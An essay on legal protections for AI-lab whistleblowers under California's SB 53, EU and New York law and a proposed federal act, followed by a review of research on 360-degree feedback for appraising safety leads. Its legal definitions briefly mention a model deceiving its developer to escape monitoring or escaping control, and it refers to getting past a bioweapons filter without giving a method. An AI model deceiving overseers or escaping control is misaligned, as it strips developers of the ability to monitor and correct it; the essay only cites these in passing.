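The law's main protections apply only to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The evaluator probably qualifies, since she tests protections against biological weapons. The engineer who knows that the new model handles longer conversations may not qualify. Red-teamers who work as contractors do not qualify, because they are not employees.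 Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken the part of the law that requires transparency about its most advanced models.

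A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot encouraging hundreds of vulnerable users to harm themselves, one at a time, would not qualify.

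Sayidali and her co-authors compare SB 53 unfavourably with the proposed federal law because of this high threshold. But the threshold doesn't apply to reports that a developer broke the transparency rules. Those rules require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and bar them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore report that her company ignored its framework without showing that anyone is in danger.

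She can take her report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Under that last condition, a compliance officer with no responsibility for AI risk might not count. The law doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, they must update the person who made the report on the investigation and any action the company has taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

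If the company retaliates, she can sue. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. She can recover her lawyers' fees and ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues.

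The burden of proof matters because an employer can usually offer another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on proof could help in a dispute like this, but it probably wouldn't apply to hers because her concerns don't seem to have involved a catastrophic risk.

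Employees outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. Luskin (2025) credits the law for this requirement in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, since some employees don't know they have any rights. From 2027, the attorney general will also publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures received from covered employees.

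### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also report directly to a public authority. They can go to the press if earlier reports got no adequate response within the deadline, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report.

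However, her report must concern a breach of the AI Act or another listed law, and the directive may not protect an evaluator in San Francisco at all. It also does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, though British law separately protects some reports of danger to health or safety.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety duties on large developers but appears to contain no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law partly fills the gap because it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law, which few other states' laws do.

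Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, when they report concerns to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. They could report any breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Someone who won a retaliation case would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and damages. An employment contract could not waive these rights.

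Gitau and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, want Congress to remove the words about an appropriate response. Suppose the evaluator warns that the filter is dangerous, and her manager adds a line about limited coverage to the report. The company could argue that it had responded appropriately, so the law didn't protect her. She would then have to prove both that she had reason to see a danger and that the response was inadequate.

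The bill is not yet law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If Congress passes neither by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

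A much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, could give staff federal protection while weakening their protection under California law. It includes whistleblower provisions, but *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that it would also override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If the draft passed in this form, lawyers would probably argue about whether SB 53's employee protections survived.

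### Three things the evaluator might report

**A broken safety commitment.** In its published framework, the company promises to have red-teamers try long conversations before it releases any model this capable. Her team skipped that testing, so she tells the head of safety and then the attorney general. SB 53 protects her even if the filter later turns out to be excellent, because a large developer that doesn't follow its framework breaks the law.

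The result could change if the company made its promise somewhere else. OpenAI, for example, publicly announced its pledge of computing power to its superalignment team. Breaking a similar pledge today would not automatically violate SB 53, though an employee might argue that the announcement misled the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

**SB 53 probably doesn't protect an evaluator who says only that a lawful launch is unwise.** In this case, the framework requires only "appropriate testing", and the company did forty hours of it. The evaluator tells her manager that the test could not have shown whether the filter fails. She is reporting a gap in the evidence, which is neither a broken rule nor a specific danger.

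She might be protected if she also says, with good grounds, that someone will probably get past the filter and obtain expert help with a biological weapon. She could also argue that calling the filter "robust" in a public system card would be materially misleading. The law exempts statements a company makes in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, but the company may find it harder to claim good faith once she has explained the problem in writing.

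This gives her an incentive to word her objection in alarming terms, which are more likely to qualify for protection, even though the cautious version is more accurate. Her colleague who thinks the virus test *overstates* a danger has even less protection. He is reporting neither a danger nor a crime, so SB 53 will be of little use to him if his team pushes him out for it.

A safety employee might send test logs to an acquaintance at METR, an outside evaluator, and ask whether forty hours of testing was enough, without having been told whether she may share them. METR is neither a government authority nor her supervisor, so SB 53 doesn't protect the disclosure, however serious the danger. The company might lawfully dismiss her for breaching confidentiality. But if she sent the same logs to the attorney general with a well-founded warning of catastrophe, the company could not lawfully punish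 her.

The proposed federal act would treat the cases similarly. For the European column, assume that she works in the EU.

| Case | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken framework commitment, reported to an authority | Protected | Uncertain, because the breach may be only of state law | Protected if it also appears to breach the AI Act |
| Lawful launch criticised internally | Usually unprotected | Usually unprotected | Usually unprotected |
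| Logs sent privately to an outside evaluator | Unprotected | Unprotected | Probably unprotected |

Most candid technical disagreement resembles the second case. Evaluators argue about whether a sample was large enough, whether a result will hold for the next model, or how much weight to give a failed attack. Reasonable experts differ on these questions. A manager may sometimes be right to reassign someone whose judgement is poor, and a court would struggle to distinguish that from punishment.

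A company can give critics more protection than the law requires. It could promise in employment contracts not to dismiss, demote or reassign anyone for filing a technical objection through its differing-opinion procedure. An employee could probably enforce such a clause more easily than a general policy that the company can rewrite.

### What a company may reasonably keep secret

The evaluator's logs might include attacks that almost worked, which would help someone trying to break the filter. Logs from real use could contain customers' medical questions or other personal details. Documents about a model's design could save a rival months of research. A company has good reason to control all of these, even when the employee who wants to share them means well.

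Governments may also demand tighter control. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in September 2026. It would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of models, and to report any acute national security risk within 72 hours. A security team working to that deadline may treat an unexplained transfer of files as theft before it asks why the employee sent them.

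Companies can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a manager reused last year's test plan.

### A written rule on outside evaluators

OpenAI's research leaders said that the three researchers the company dismissed in October had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (full statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Korbak, one of the three, wrote that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how clear the policies were. A short written rule would at least have given both sides specific wording to cite.

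It might read:

> You may discuss test methods, results and doubts about our safety work with METR and Apollo without asking first. Ask the evaluation liaison before you share source code, model designs or working attacks. Never share customers' personal data. The liaison will answer within one working day. If the answer is no, the liaison will give a written reason that the evaluator may also see. Use the shared workspace, not your own phone. If you share something by mistake, report it within a day and we won't discipline you for an honest error. You never need permission to consult your own lawyer or to make a report that the law protects.

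The liaison shouldn't belong to the team whose work the evaluators are examining, or a manager could block criticism of his own test. The board should see a list of refusals every quarter. The company also has to enforce the rule equally for everyone, whether or not they have criticised a launch.

Under this rule, the evaluator could ask METR about the forty hours, and it would be clear that she was allowed to. But she would need the liaison's approval to send a successful attack. Anthropic's instructions to staff about METR already work somewhat like this.

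METR's staff, as outside evaluators, need protection too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended "safe harbors", or legal protection for outside evaluators who test models in good faith.

### How far the law should go

The main argument for wider protection is that staff may recognise a danger before legislators have made it illegal. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that federal employees have for decades been able to report "substantial and specific" dangers, and that courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. Private AI developers now handle risks at least as serious as those at many government agencies.

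The protections also have gaps for some people who are especially well placed to notice problems. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects an outside evaluator's employee who finds that a developer has hidden a bad result, because she doesn't work for the developer. Staff on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and the federal bill doesn't mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose covering both groups.

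They would also state that double back pay includes shares. Suppose the evaluator earns $280,000 a year in salary and the same amount in shares, and wins her case after a year without work. Double back pay would be $560,000 if the court counted only her salary and $1.12 million if it counted both. At present she could not be sure which amount a court would award.

Another of their proposals would make it illegal to use a contract to discourage protected reports. An SEC rule already prohibits this for reports to the SEC. Such a ban would have applied to agreements like OpenAI's exit agreements even if nobody had lost any shares.

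Critics of wider protection have some good arguments. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators must weigh useful disclosures against companies' legitimate trade secrets, although it prefers the federal bill to SB 53. Vague standards could also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who has ever complained. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as they already do under California's general whistleblower law. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report first. The company could still rebut the presumption, but it would need good records and probably a lawyer.

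Protecting contractors, visa holders and shares seems fairly easy to justify, because it places little burden on a company that doesn't retaliate. Protecting disclosures to the public is harder. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unprecedented in the United States. They would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed, when an employee reasonably believes that those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation, or when a serious danger is imminent. They exclude classified information, but a working method for getting past a biological weapons filter may not be classified, and nobody can take it back once it is online. A safer law would protect the warning that the filter fails, but not publication of the method.

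None of these proposals would do much to protect an evaluator who thinks a lawful test is inadequate. A law could instead require large developers to have a procedure for differing opinions and forbid them from punishing anyone who uses it. A court would then decide only whether she had used the procedure and been punished for it, and could leave judgments about the test's quality to people who understand filters. Employees might file weak objections just to gain protection, so the law would have to let the company reject those quickly and still discipline people for unrelated reasons.

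## What multi-rater feedback measures and what it changes

The law gives little protection to an evaluator who calls a lawful test inadequate, so a good deal depends on how her manager treats her. The head of safety may not know how the manager treats his team, because the manager probably behaves better in front of his own boss. The company could ask the team. *Multi-rater feedback*, also called 360-degree feedback, collects ratings of one person from several groups, usually the person's manager, peers and subordinates. Subordinates' ratings of their manager are called *upward feedback*.

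Psychologists have studied multi-rater feedback for decades, mostly among managers in ordinary businesses, so their results can only suggest how well it would work in a team that tests AI models.

### How a round works

Suppose the evaluator's manager has four direct reports, including her. A typical round goes like this:

1. The manager and the personnel department agree on who will rate him, for example his boss, four peers and all four reports. If he chose alone, he could leave out anyone who has argued with him.
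2. Each rater gets the same questionnaire, with perhaps 20 to 40 statements about things they could have seen him do, such as "He listens to people who disagree with him."
3. The raters mark each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), or say that they haven't seen enough to judge. He also rates himself.
4. An outside firm collects the answers and averages them within each group. It withholds or merges the results of any group that is too small to hide who said what. The boss's ratings usually appear separately, since he has only one boss and can't mistake who gave them.
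5. The manager receives a report with the averages and any written comments, and ideally goes through it with a coach.
6. He picks one or two things to change and talks to his team about them. Many companies repeat the round a year later.

For the statement about disagreement, his report might show these results:

| Who rated him | Number of raters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Himself | 1 | 5 |
| His boss | 1 | 4 |
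| Peers | 4 | 3.75 |
| Direct reports | 4 | 2.75 |

The company might conclude that he accepts disagreement from people senior to him but resents it from people junior to him. That would fit the ratings, but the low average comes from only four people, and one or two of them may rate everyone harshly.

### How closely raters agree

*Inter-rater reliability* is how closely two raters of the same person agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings* (Conway and Huffcutt, 1997) combined the results of earlier studies to estimate it for each group of raters, along with how closely the groups agreed with one another. In the table, the figure for a group paired with itself is the agreement between two of its members, and the other figures are correlations between groups.

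| | Subordinates | Peers | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinates | 0.30 | | |
| Peers | 0.22 | 0.37 | |
| Supervisors | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| The person rated | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Two subordinates rating the same manager agree only weakly, so if one gives him a low score, the other may well not. People's ratings of themselves have little relation to the ratings others give them, and the least to those from their subordinates.

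Some of the disagreement between groups is noise, because two unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This gives 0.22 / √(0.30 × 0.50), or about 0.57, for subordinates and supervisors, and about 0.79 for peers and supervisors. So even if a company asked an unlimited number of people in each group, subordinates and supervisors would still partly disagree about who the good managers are. Conway and Huffcutt likewise concluded, with some qualifications, that the groups see performance somewhat differently.

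The best argument for asking subordinates is that they may see behavior their manager's superiors don't. The head of safety may rate the evaluator's manager highly because he delivers reports on time and is pleasant in meetings, but she learns little from either about what happens when a junior colleague questions his test plan.

Agreement tended to be lower for managerial jobs and for complex ones. Running a safety team is both managerial and complex, so 0.30 may be too high for this manager.

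*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, by Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt, put the agreement between supervisors on overall performance at 0.52 in 1996. More recent research, which stops a few very large studies from dominating the result, has raised the estimate to 0.65, or 0.57 for managerial jobs. The higher estimates are encouraging for ordinary appraisals, but they don't establish that subordinates agree with each other more than Conway and Huffcutt found in 1997.

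### How many raters a score needs

An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating, because one person's harshness tends to cancel another's generosity. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. If the reliability of one rater is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.30 and four subordinates, the formula gives 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63. The table shows the results for all three of Conway and Huffcutt's figures.

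| Number of raters | Subordinates | Peers | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

People often treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum for decisions about individuals. Reaching it takes ratings from about ten subordinates, and the manager has four. But most companies base appraisals on one supervisor's rating, which has a reliability of only 0.50, lower than that of four subordinates' combined ratings.

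With a reliability of 0.63, scores can easily rank two managers in the wrong order. If scores follow a bell curve and two randomly chosen managers are each rated by four direct reports, the one with the higher average would really be the better regarded about 79% of the time. With ten reports each, this rises to about 86%.

Suppose that single ratings of different managers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard error of an average of four ratings is 0.8 × √(0.70 / 4), or about 0.33 points, so the 95% interval around the manager's score of 2.75 is roughly 2.1 to 3.4. Another manager who scored 3.5 from four reports could easily be no better.

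This interval estimates how he would score with a large number of similar subordinates. If the company only wants to know how his present team rates him, it needs no margin of error, because it has asked all four members, provided they answered honestly. An average of 2.75 is then enough reason to ask what is going on in the team, though it would be a poor reason to promote someone else over him.

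Adding raters helps much more than lengthening the questionnaire. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found that raters were always more consistent with themselves than with each other. If one of the four generally dislikes the manager, that dislike will affect all forty of their answers. The company could add six people who have seen him handle disagreement, such as former reports or red-teamers who worked on his last two launches, bringing the total to ten.

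The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and judge independently. If the manager's four subordinates discuss the manager over lunch and agree on a view, their answers will match closely, but the company will have something closer to one opinion than four. The result is also sensitive to *r*. If *r* is only 0.20 between two subordinates of a safety lead, four of them give a reliability of 0.50, and the company would need sixteen to reach 0.80.

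Raters can also agree and be wrong. Four people may all like a manager who lets weak test reports through without comment.

### How much of a rating comes from the rater

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) examined where the differences between ratings come from, using two samples of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves.

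The raters' habits, such as being generous or strict, accounted for 62% of the variation in the first sample and 53% in the second. The managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. The remaining 5% or so came from bosses and subordinates seeing a manager from different positions.

This finding is a fair warning about relying on a single rating, though people sometimes quote it as proof that ratings measure the rater and are therefore worthless. An average of four ratings is less affected by the raters' habits, as long as those habits are unrelated. In the first sample, averaging would reduce the part due to habits from 62 to about 15.5 and leave the 21 for performance unchanged, so performance would matter more than habits.

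Some of the differences attributed to raters' habits may also be real information. Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon argued in 2000 that raters can disagree because they have seen different things. The evaluator may give her manager a 1 for listening because he brushed aside her doubt about the filter, while a colleague who has never contradicted him gives him a 4. Averaging the ratings can hide the score from the one person who knows how he treats dissent, as it can in a survey of psychological safety.

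Researchers have also disagreed about whether each group of raters should have a separate line in the report. In 1998 Mount and colleagues claimed that two subordinates' ratings are no more alike than a subordinate's and a boss's, and Scullen's analysis found only small differences between the groups. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater source effects are alive and well after all*, replied that such studies had used badly specified statistical models, which hid real differences between the groups. The reply is plausible and fits Conway and Huffcutt's figures, in which subordinates agreed somewhat more with each other than with supervisors. Separate lines also prevent everyone else's more favourable scores from hiding those of four subordinates.

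### Whether managers improve

Feedback of any kind has mixed effects. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person who got feedback did better than about 66% of those who got none. But performance fell in more than a third of cases.

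Neither chance nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain the falls in performance. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works by moving people's attention, and works less well the more it turns their attention from the task to themselves. "You ended the discussion before she had explained which attacks were missing" shows the manager something he can do differently on Wednesday, while "Your team thinks you are arrogant" is more likely to make him wonder who said it.

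Much of their evidence came from simple tasks and from feedback that had nothing to do with colleagues' ratings, so the 0.41 is a poor forecast for a 360-degree programme. James Smither, Manuel London and Richard Reilly (2005) came closer in *Does Performance Improve Following Multisource Feedback?*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies that followed people over time. The gains were small:

| Whose later ratings | Average change, in standard deviations |
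|---|---|
| Direct reports | 0.15 |
| Supervisors | 0.15 |
| Peers | 0.05 |
| The person rated | −0.04 |

If the standard deviation of managers' averages from four reports is about 0.55 points, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations is less than a tenth of a point. The company could detect such a gain only across a large number of managers, because a single manager's score can be off by more than half a point in either direction.

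Even a larger rise in one manager's score may only reflect a change in who rated him. If one of his four direct reports gave him a 2 and is replaced by someone who gives him a 4, his average rises by half a point. When the same four people rate him twice, their personal strictness largely cancels out, so the change in his score is more trustworthy than a comparison with another manager.

Very low scores also tend to rise by themselves, because they are partly bad luck. With a reliability of 0.63, a manager who scores one point below average should expect to score only 0.63 points below it the next time, even if he changes nothing. A company that sends its ten worst-rated managers on a course will therefore see most of them improve, even if the course has no effect.

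Alan Walker and Smither's *A Five-Year Study of Upward Feedback* followed 252 managers through five annual rounds and allowed for this effect. Managers who began with poor or moderate ratings improved by more than it could explain. Those who met their direct reports to discuss the results improved more than those who didn't. Managers also improved more in years when they had discussed the previous year's feedback than in years when they hadn't.

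Comparing the same manager across years is especially valuable because the managers who hold meetings might otherwise be the ones who were going to improve anyway. The comparison doesn't rule out that a manager both holds the meeting and behaves better in a year when he has more time. The direct reports who attended the meetings also gave the later ratings, and they may have rated their manager higher because he asked for their views. Still, a meeting takes an hour, and few other parts of a feedback programme have evidence this direct.

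Coaching also seems to help a little. In a 2003 study by Smither and colleagues, 404 of 1,361 senior managers went through their feedback with an executive coach. A year later, their ratings from direct reports and supervisors had improved by 0.17 standard deviations more than the other managers' ratings. The coached managers had also set more specific goals and asked their supervisors for ideas more often. The researchers had not assigned the coaches at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

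Smither, London and Reilly drew on theory and earlier studies to list conditions that make improvement more likely. The feedback has to show that change is needed, and managers have to accept this, believe they can change, set suitable goals and act on them. In their own meta-analysis, ratings from direct reports improved more when the company used the feedback only for development and not for decisions about pay or promotion.

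The evaluator's manager, who gave himself a 5 for listening, may not accept that he needs to change. He could attribute the 2.75 to one resentful employee, and the weak agreement between subordinates gives him a good reason to. If his boss also sees the report and asks what he plans to do about it, he can't dismiss the score so easily.

These studies mostly use later ratings to measure improvement. None shows that managers who score higher for listening hear about flawed tests more often.

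### Signed and unsigned ratings

David Antonioni's *The Effects of Feedback Accountability on Upward Appraisal Ratings* (1994) compared named and anonymous upward feedback among real managers and their subordinates. Subordinates who had to identify themselves gave higher ratings and were less comfortable with the process than those who answered anonymously. The managers, however, thought better of feedback when they knew who had given it.

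The named subordinates' discomfort suggests that at least some of them softened their answers, and they had an obvious reason to. Their higher ratings alone don't prove this, since anonymity could also encourage people to be unfairly harsh.

Direct comparisons of this kind are rare, but laboratory studies fit the same pattern. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played supervisors and rated a fictitious subordinate on a clerical task. Some expected to meet him afterwards to give their feedback. When his work was poor, they rated it more leniently than the students who did not expect to meet him.

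The students held the more powerful role, and the subordinate was fictional. A real employee rating her boss has much more to fear. If people soften their ratings mainly when the truth is unpleasant, signed feedback will overrate bad managers more than good ones, and the company most needs to know about the bad ones.

In the same experiment, students who saw how the subordinate had supposedly rated himself were also more lenient about poor work, and those who both saw this and expected to meet him gave the highest ratings. A company can easily avoid the self-rating's influence by not showing the manager's self-rating to raters until they have answered.

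Anonymity also has drawbacks. London, Smither and Dennis Adsit argued in *Accountability* (1997) that feedback will achieve little if raters aren't accountable for its accuracy or usefulness, if managers don't have to use it, or if companies don't have to pay for the support managers need to change. Nobody can ask an anonymous rater what she meant, and she can rush through the form by ticking the middle of every scale, or take revenge for a bad appraisal.

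A third party can partly solve this problem by keeping raters anonymous, asking them for an example to support any very high or very low score, and checking that the example makes sense before the manager sees it. If a manager has only four direct reports, the example may identify the writer, as comments in a staff survey can. The third party should then ask the writer whether she would rather leave it out.

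The manager needs the same caution when he meets with the team. If he opens by asking who gave him a 1, Walker and Smither's result is unlikely to apply. He can instead say that his score for listening was low and ask what he should do differently at the next launch. People can answer that without revealing how they rated him.

### When ratings decide pay or promotion

Earlier studies were split roughly evenly on whether people rate others more generously when the ratings affect pay or promotion. *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings used for administrative decisions, such as pay and promotion, were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings collected for research or employee development. The gap was larger in real workplaces, where managers rated their own subordinates.

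On the five-point scale in the manager's example, a third of a standard deviation is about 0.27 points. If everyone's score rose by that amount, the managers' ranking would stay the same, and the company could simply expect higher scores. In practice, scores have little room to rise. Robert Bretz, George Milkovich and Walter Read reported in a 1992 review that companies commonly put 60 to 70% of employees in the top two categories of a five-category scale, which makes it hard to tell a good performer from an excellent one.

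Inflation does more damage when it differs between managers. Suppose two managers would average 3.8 and 3.2 if their staff rated them honestly. The first takes disagreement well, so his staff add only 0.1 when the ratings will affect pay. The second bears grudges, so his staff add 0.9 out of fear. The company then sees 3.9 and 4.1, and gives the second manager the bigger bonus.

Most of the evidence on leniency concerns bosses who rate their subordinates. In *A Field Study of the Effects of Rating Purpose on the Quality of Multisource Ratings*, Gary Greguras and colleagues (2003) studied ratings from peers and subordinates. Differences between managers accounted for a larger share of the variation in subordinates' ratings when the ratings were for development than when they were for administrative decisions, such as pay. Peers' ratings were about equally good for either purpose. So using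 ratings to decide pay seems to do the most harm to subordinates' ratings, which a company needs to learn how managers treat the people below them.

Keeping the ratings for development avoids much of this. But it also means that a manager with terrible upward feedback can still get his usual bonus, and Smither and his co-authors would expect little change from a manager who sees no need to change. The company has to tell raters how it will use the ratings before they answer, and then keep to that. If it promises to use them only for development and a promotion committee reads them anyway, the four reports will probably find out and be less candid in the next questionnaire.

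## Using multi-rater feedback to appraise safety leaders and their critics

The evaluator's manager leads safety research at the developer, so the company needs to know how he treats people who object to his tests. The feedback on him may be too kind, because some of it comes from people who depend on him. The company also has to appraise the evaluator, and the feedback on her may be too harsh if some of it comes from colleagues whose launch she tried to delay.

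### Ten things a safety lead does or doesn't do

The questionnaire could ask how often he did each of these things over the past year when he had reason to. Raters would answer from 1 (never) to 5 (always), or tick "I had no chance to see".

1. Asked what a test could have missed before he called a safeguard adequate.
2. Changed a plan after a team member's objection.
3. Gave a technical reason when he rejected an objection.
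4. Reported a result that weakened our case.
5. Passed a doubt to the launch review without softening it.
6. Admitted a mistake in his own work in front of the team.
7. Invited someone outside the team to criticise a test he had designed.
8. Corrected a claim that overstated a danger.
9. Gave good assignments to people who had recently disagreed with him.
10. Asked someone to soften a finding without giving a technical reason (the firm that runs the survey reverses this score).

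On many questionnaires, raters instead score whether a manager is approachable or respectful. He can earn a 5 by being charming and letting weak reports through, and lose points for sending a bad report back the night before a review. The ten items are about events, so someone can check the answers. If three people say he softened a doubt, the original note and the launch review minutes will probably show whether he did.

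The second item alone would reward a lead who gives in to everybody, so the third gives him credit for explaining a refusal. The eighth protects a lead who tells a worried team that its virus test exaggerates the danger, because the team might resent him for saying so even if he is right.

The "no chance to see" option matters a good deal. Suppose ten people answer the third item. Four have seen him reject an objection, and they give him 1, 1, 2 and 4, an average of 2.0. The other six have never seen him do so. If the form makes them give a rating and they tick 4 out of goodwill, his average rises to 3.2, and the company concludes that he handles objections fairly well.

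### Who rates him, and who sees the answers

The manager has four direct reports, too few for a reliable score or much privacy. The company could add two former reports and four red-teamers from his last two launches, and group all ten as people who have worked under him. Five peers, including members of the launch review, would form a second group. His boss's rating would appear separately.

A safety lead shouldn't choose his own raters. The personnel department can draw up the list from project records, and he can ask it to remove a name if he gives a reason. A lead who picks people he gets on with may pick people who have never challenged him. In a study described by the Mendoza School of Business, employees who had good relationships with their supervisors were less likely to raise concerns about risks. Such employees could truthfully report that he has never dismissed their objections,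 because they may never have raised any.

The firm that runs the survey should withhold any score that is based on fewer than five answers. In the example above, only four people had seen him reject an objection, so he wouldn't get a score for that item this year. The firm could keep the four answers and combine them with next year's. Withholding the score is frustrating because the item is one of the most informative on the list, but the four people would be easy to guess if the firm reported it.

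| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| The outside firm | Every answer, with names |
| The lead | Averages, and comments whose writers have agreed to release them |
| His boss | The same averages, and the lead's plan for what to change |
| His team | The results he discusses with them, including his lowest score |
| The board's safety committee | Averages across all safety leads, and the number of inquiries |

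The ratings are confidential but not anonymous, because the firm knows the names. The company should say so, and also that a court might order the firm to produce them. Knowing the names lets the firm compare the same person's ratings from year to year, which is useful for protecting critics.

### Pay, development or an inquiry

The case for using the scores only for development is that subordinates' ratings seem more informative when no money depends on them. A lead whose bonus isn't tied to the scores may also find it easier to admit a problem.

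But if a safety lead buries objections for three years and keeps his bonus, his staff will notice and may decide that filling in the feedback form is pointless. People who favour consequences for such leads also point out that companies pay managers for results, and that a safety lead who keeps bad news from the launch review has failed at a central part of the job.

A middle course is to keep the scores out of the pay formula but require an investigation when they stay low. If the people who worked under a lead give him an overall score below 2.5 in two consecutive annual rounds, with at least eight raters each time, the board's safety committee appoints someone to find out why.

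To estimate how often this rule would lead to a false accusation, we again assume that single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and that the agreement between two raters is 0.30. The standard error of an average from ten raters is then 0.8 × √(0.70 / 10), or 0.21 points. The table shows the chance of an inquiry if each round draws a fresh set of raters.

| The lead's true score | Raters | Below 2.5 in one round | Below 2.5 in both |
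|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 4 | 18% | 3% |
| 2.8 | 10 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2.2 | 10 | 92% | 85% |

In practice, many of the same people will rate the lead both times, and harsh raters tend to stay harsh. The chance of a false alarm for a lead at 2.8 would then be between 0.6% and 8%. That risk is tolerable if an alarm leads to an inquiry, but less so if it leads to a smaller bonus.

The investigator should come from outside the lead's chain of command. She reads his test plans, the objections to them and what reached the launch review, and she checks who got which assignments after a disagreement. She interviews the whole team but never sees who gave which rating. If she finds that he hid a result or punished someone, the company disciplines him on that evidence, which he can see and contest. She clears him if it turns out that his team disliked him for correcting its exaggerations.

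This seems the best of the three arrangements, though it has drawbacks. Raters know that low scores can lead to an inquiry, so some will soften their answers, and a person with a grudge may recruit others. The rule is also slow. A developer that releases a model every few weeks could release a dozen between the first low score and the second, so an allegation of retaliation should go to the compliance officer at once.

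### How managers rate people who challenge them

Colleagues who mean to rate a safety evaluator's work may rate her objection instead. The best-known evidence comes from *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012), which distinguishes speaking up to change accepted policies or practices (*challenging voice*) from speaking up to defend them (*supportive voice*).

The Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies:

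- In a field study, Burris collected data on 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. Those who challenged more got lower performance ratings, and those who were supportive got higher ones.
- In an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals played the manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported the way things were done. They rated the challenger as a poorer performer, less loyal and more threatening, and were less likely to take up the challenger's ideas.
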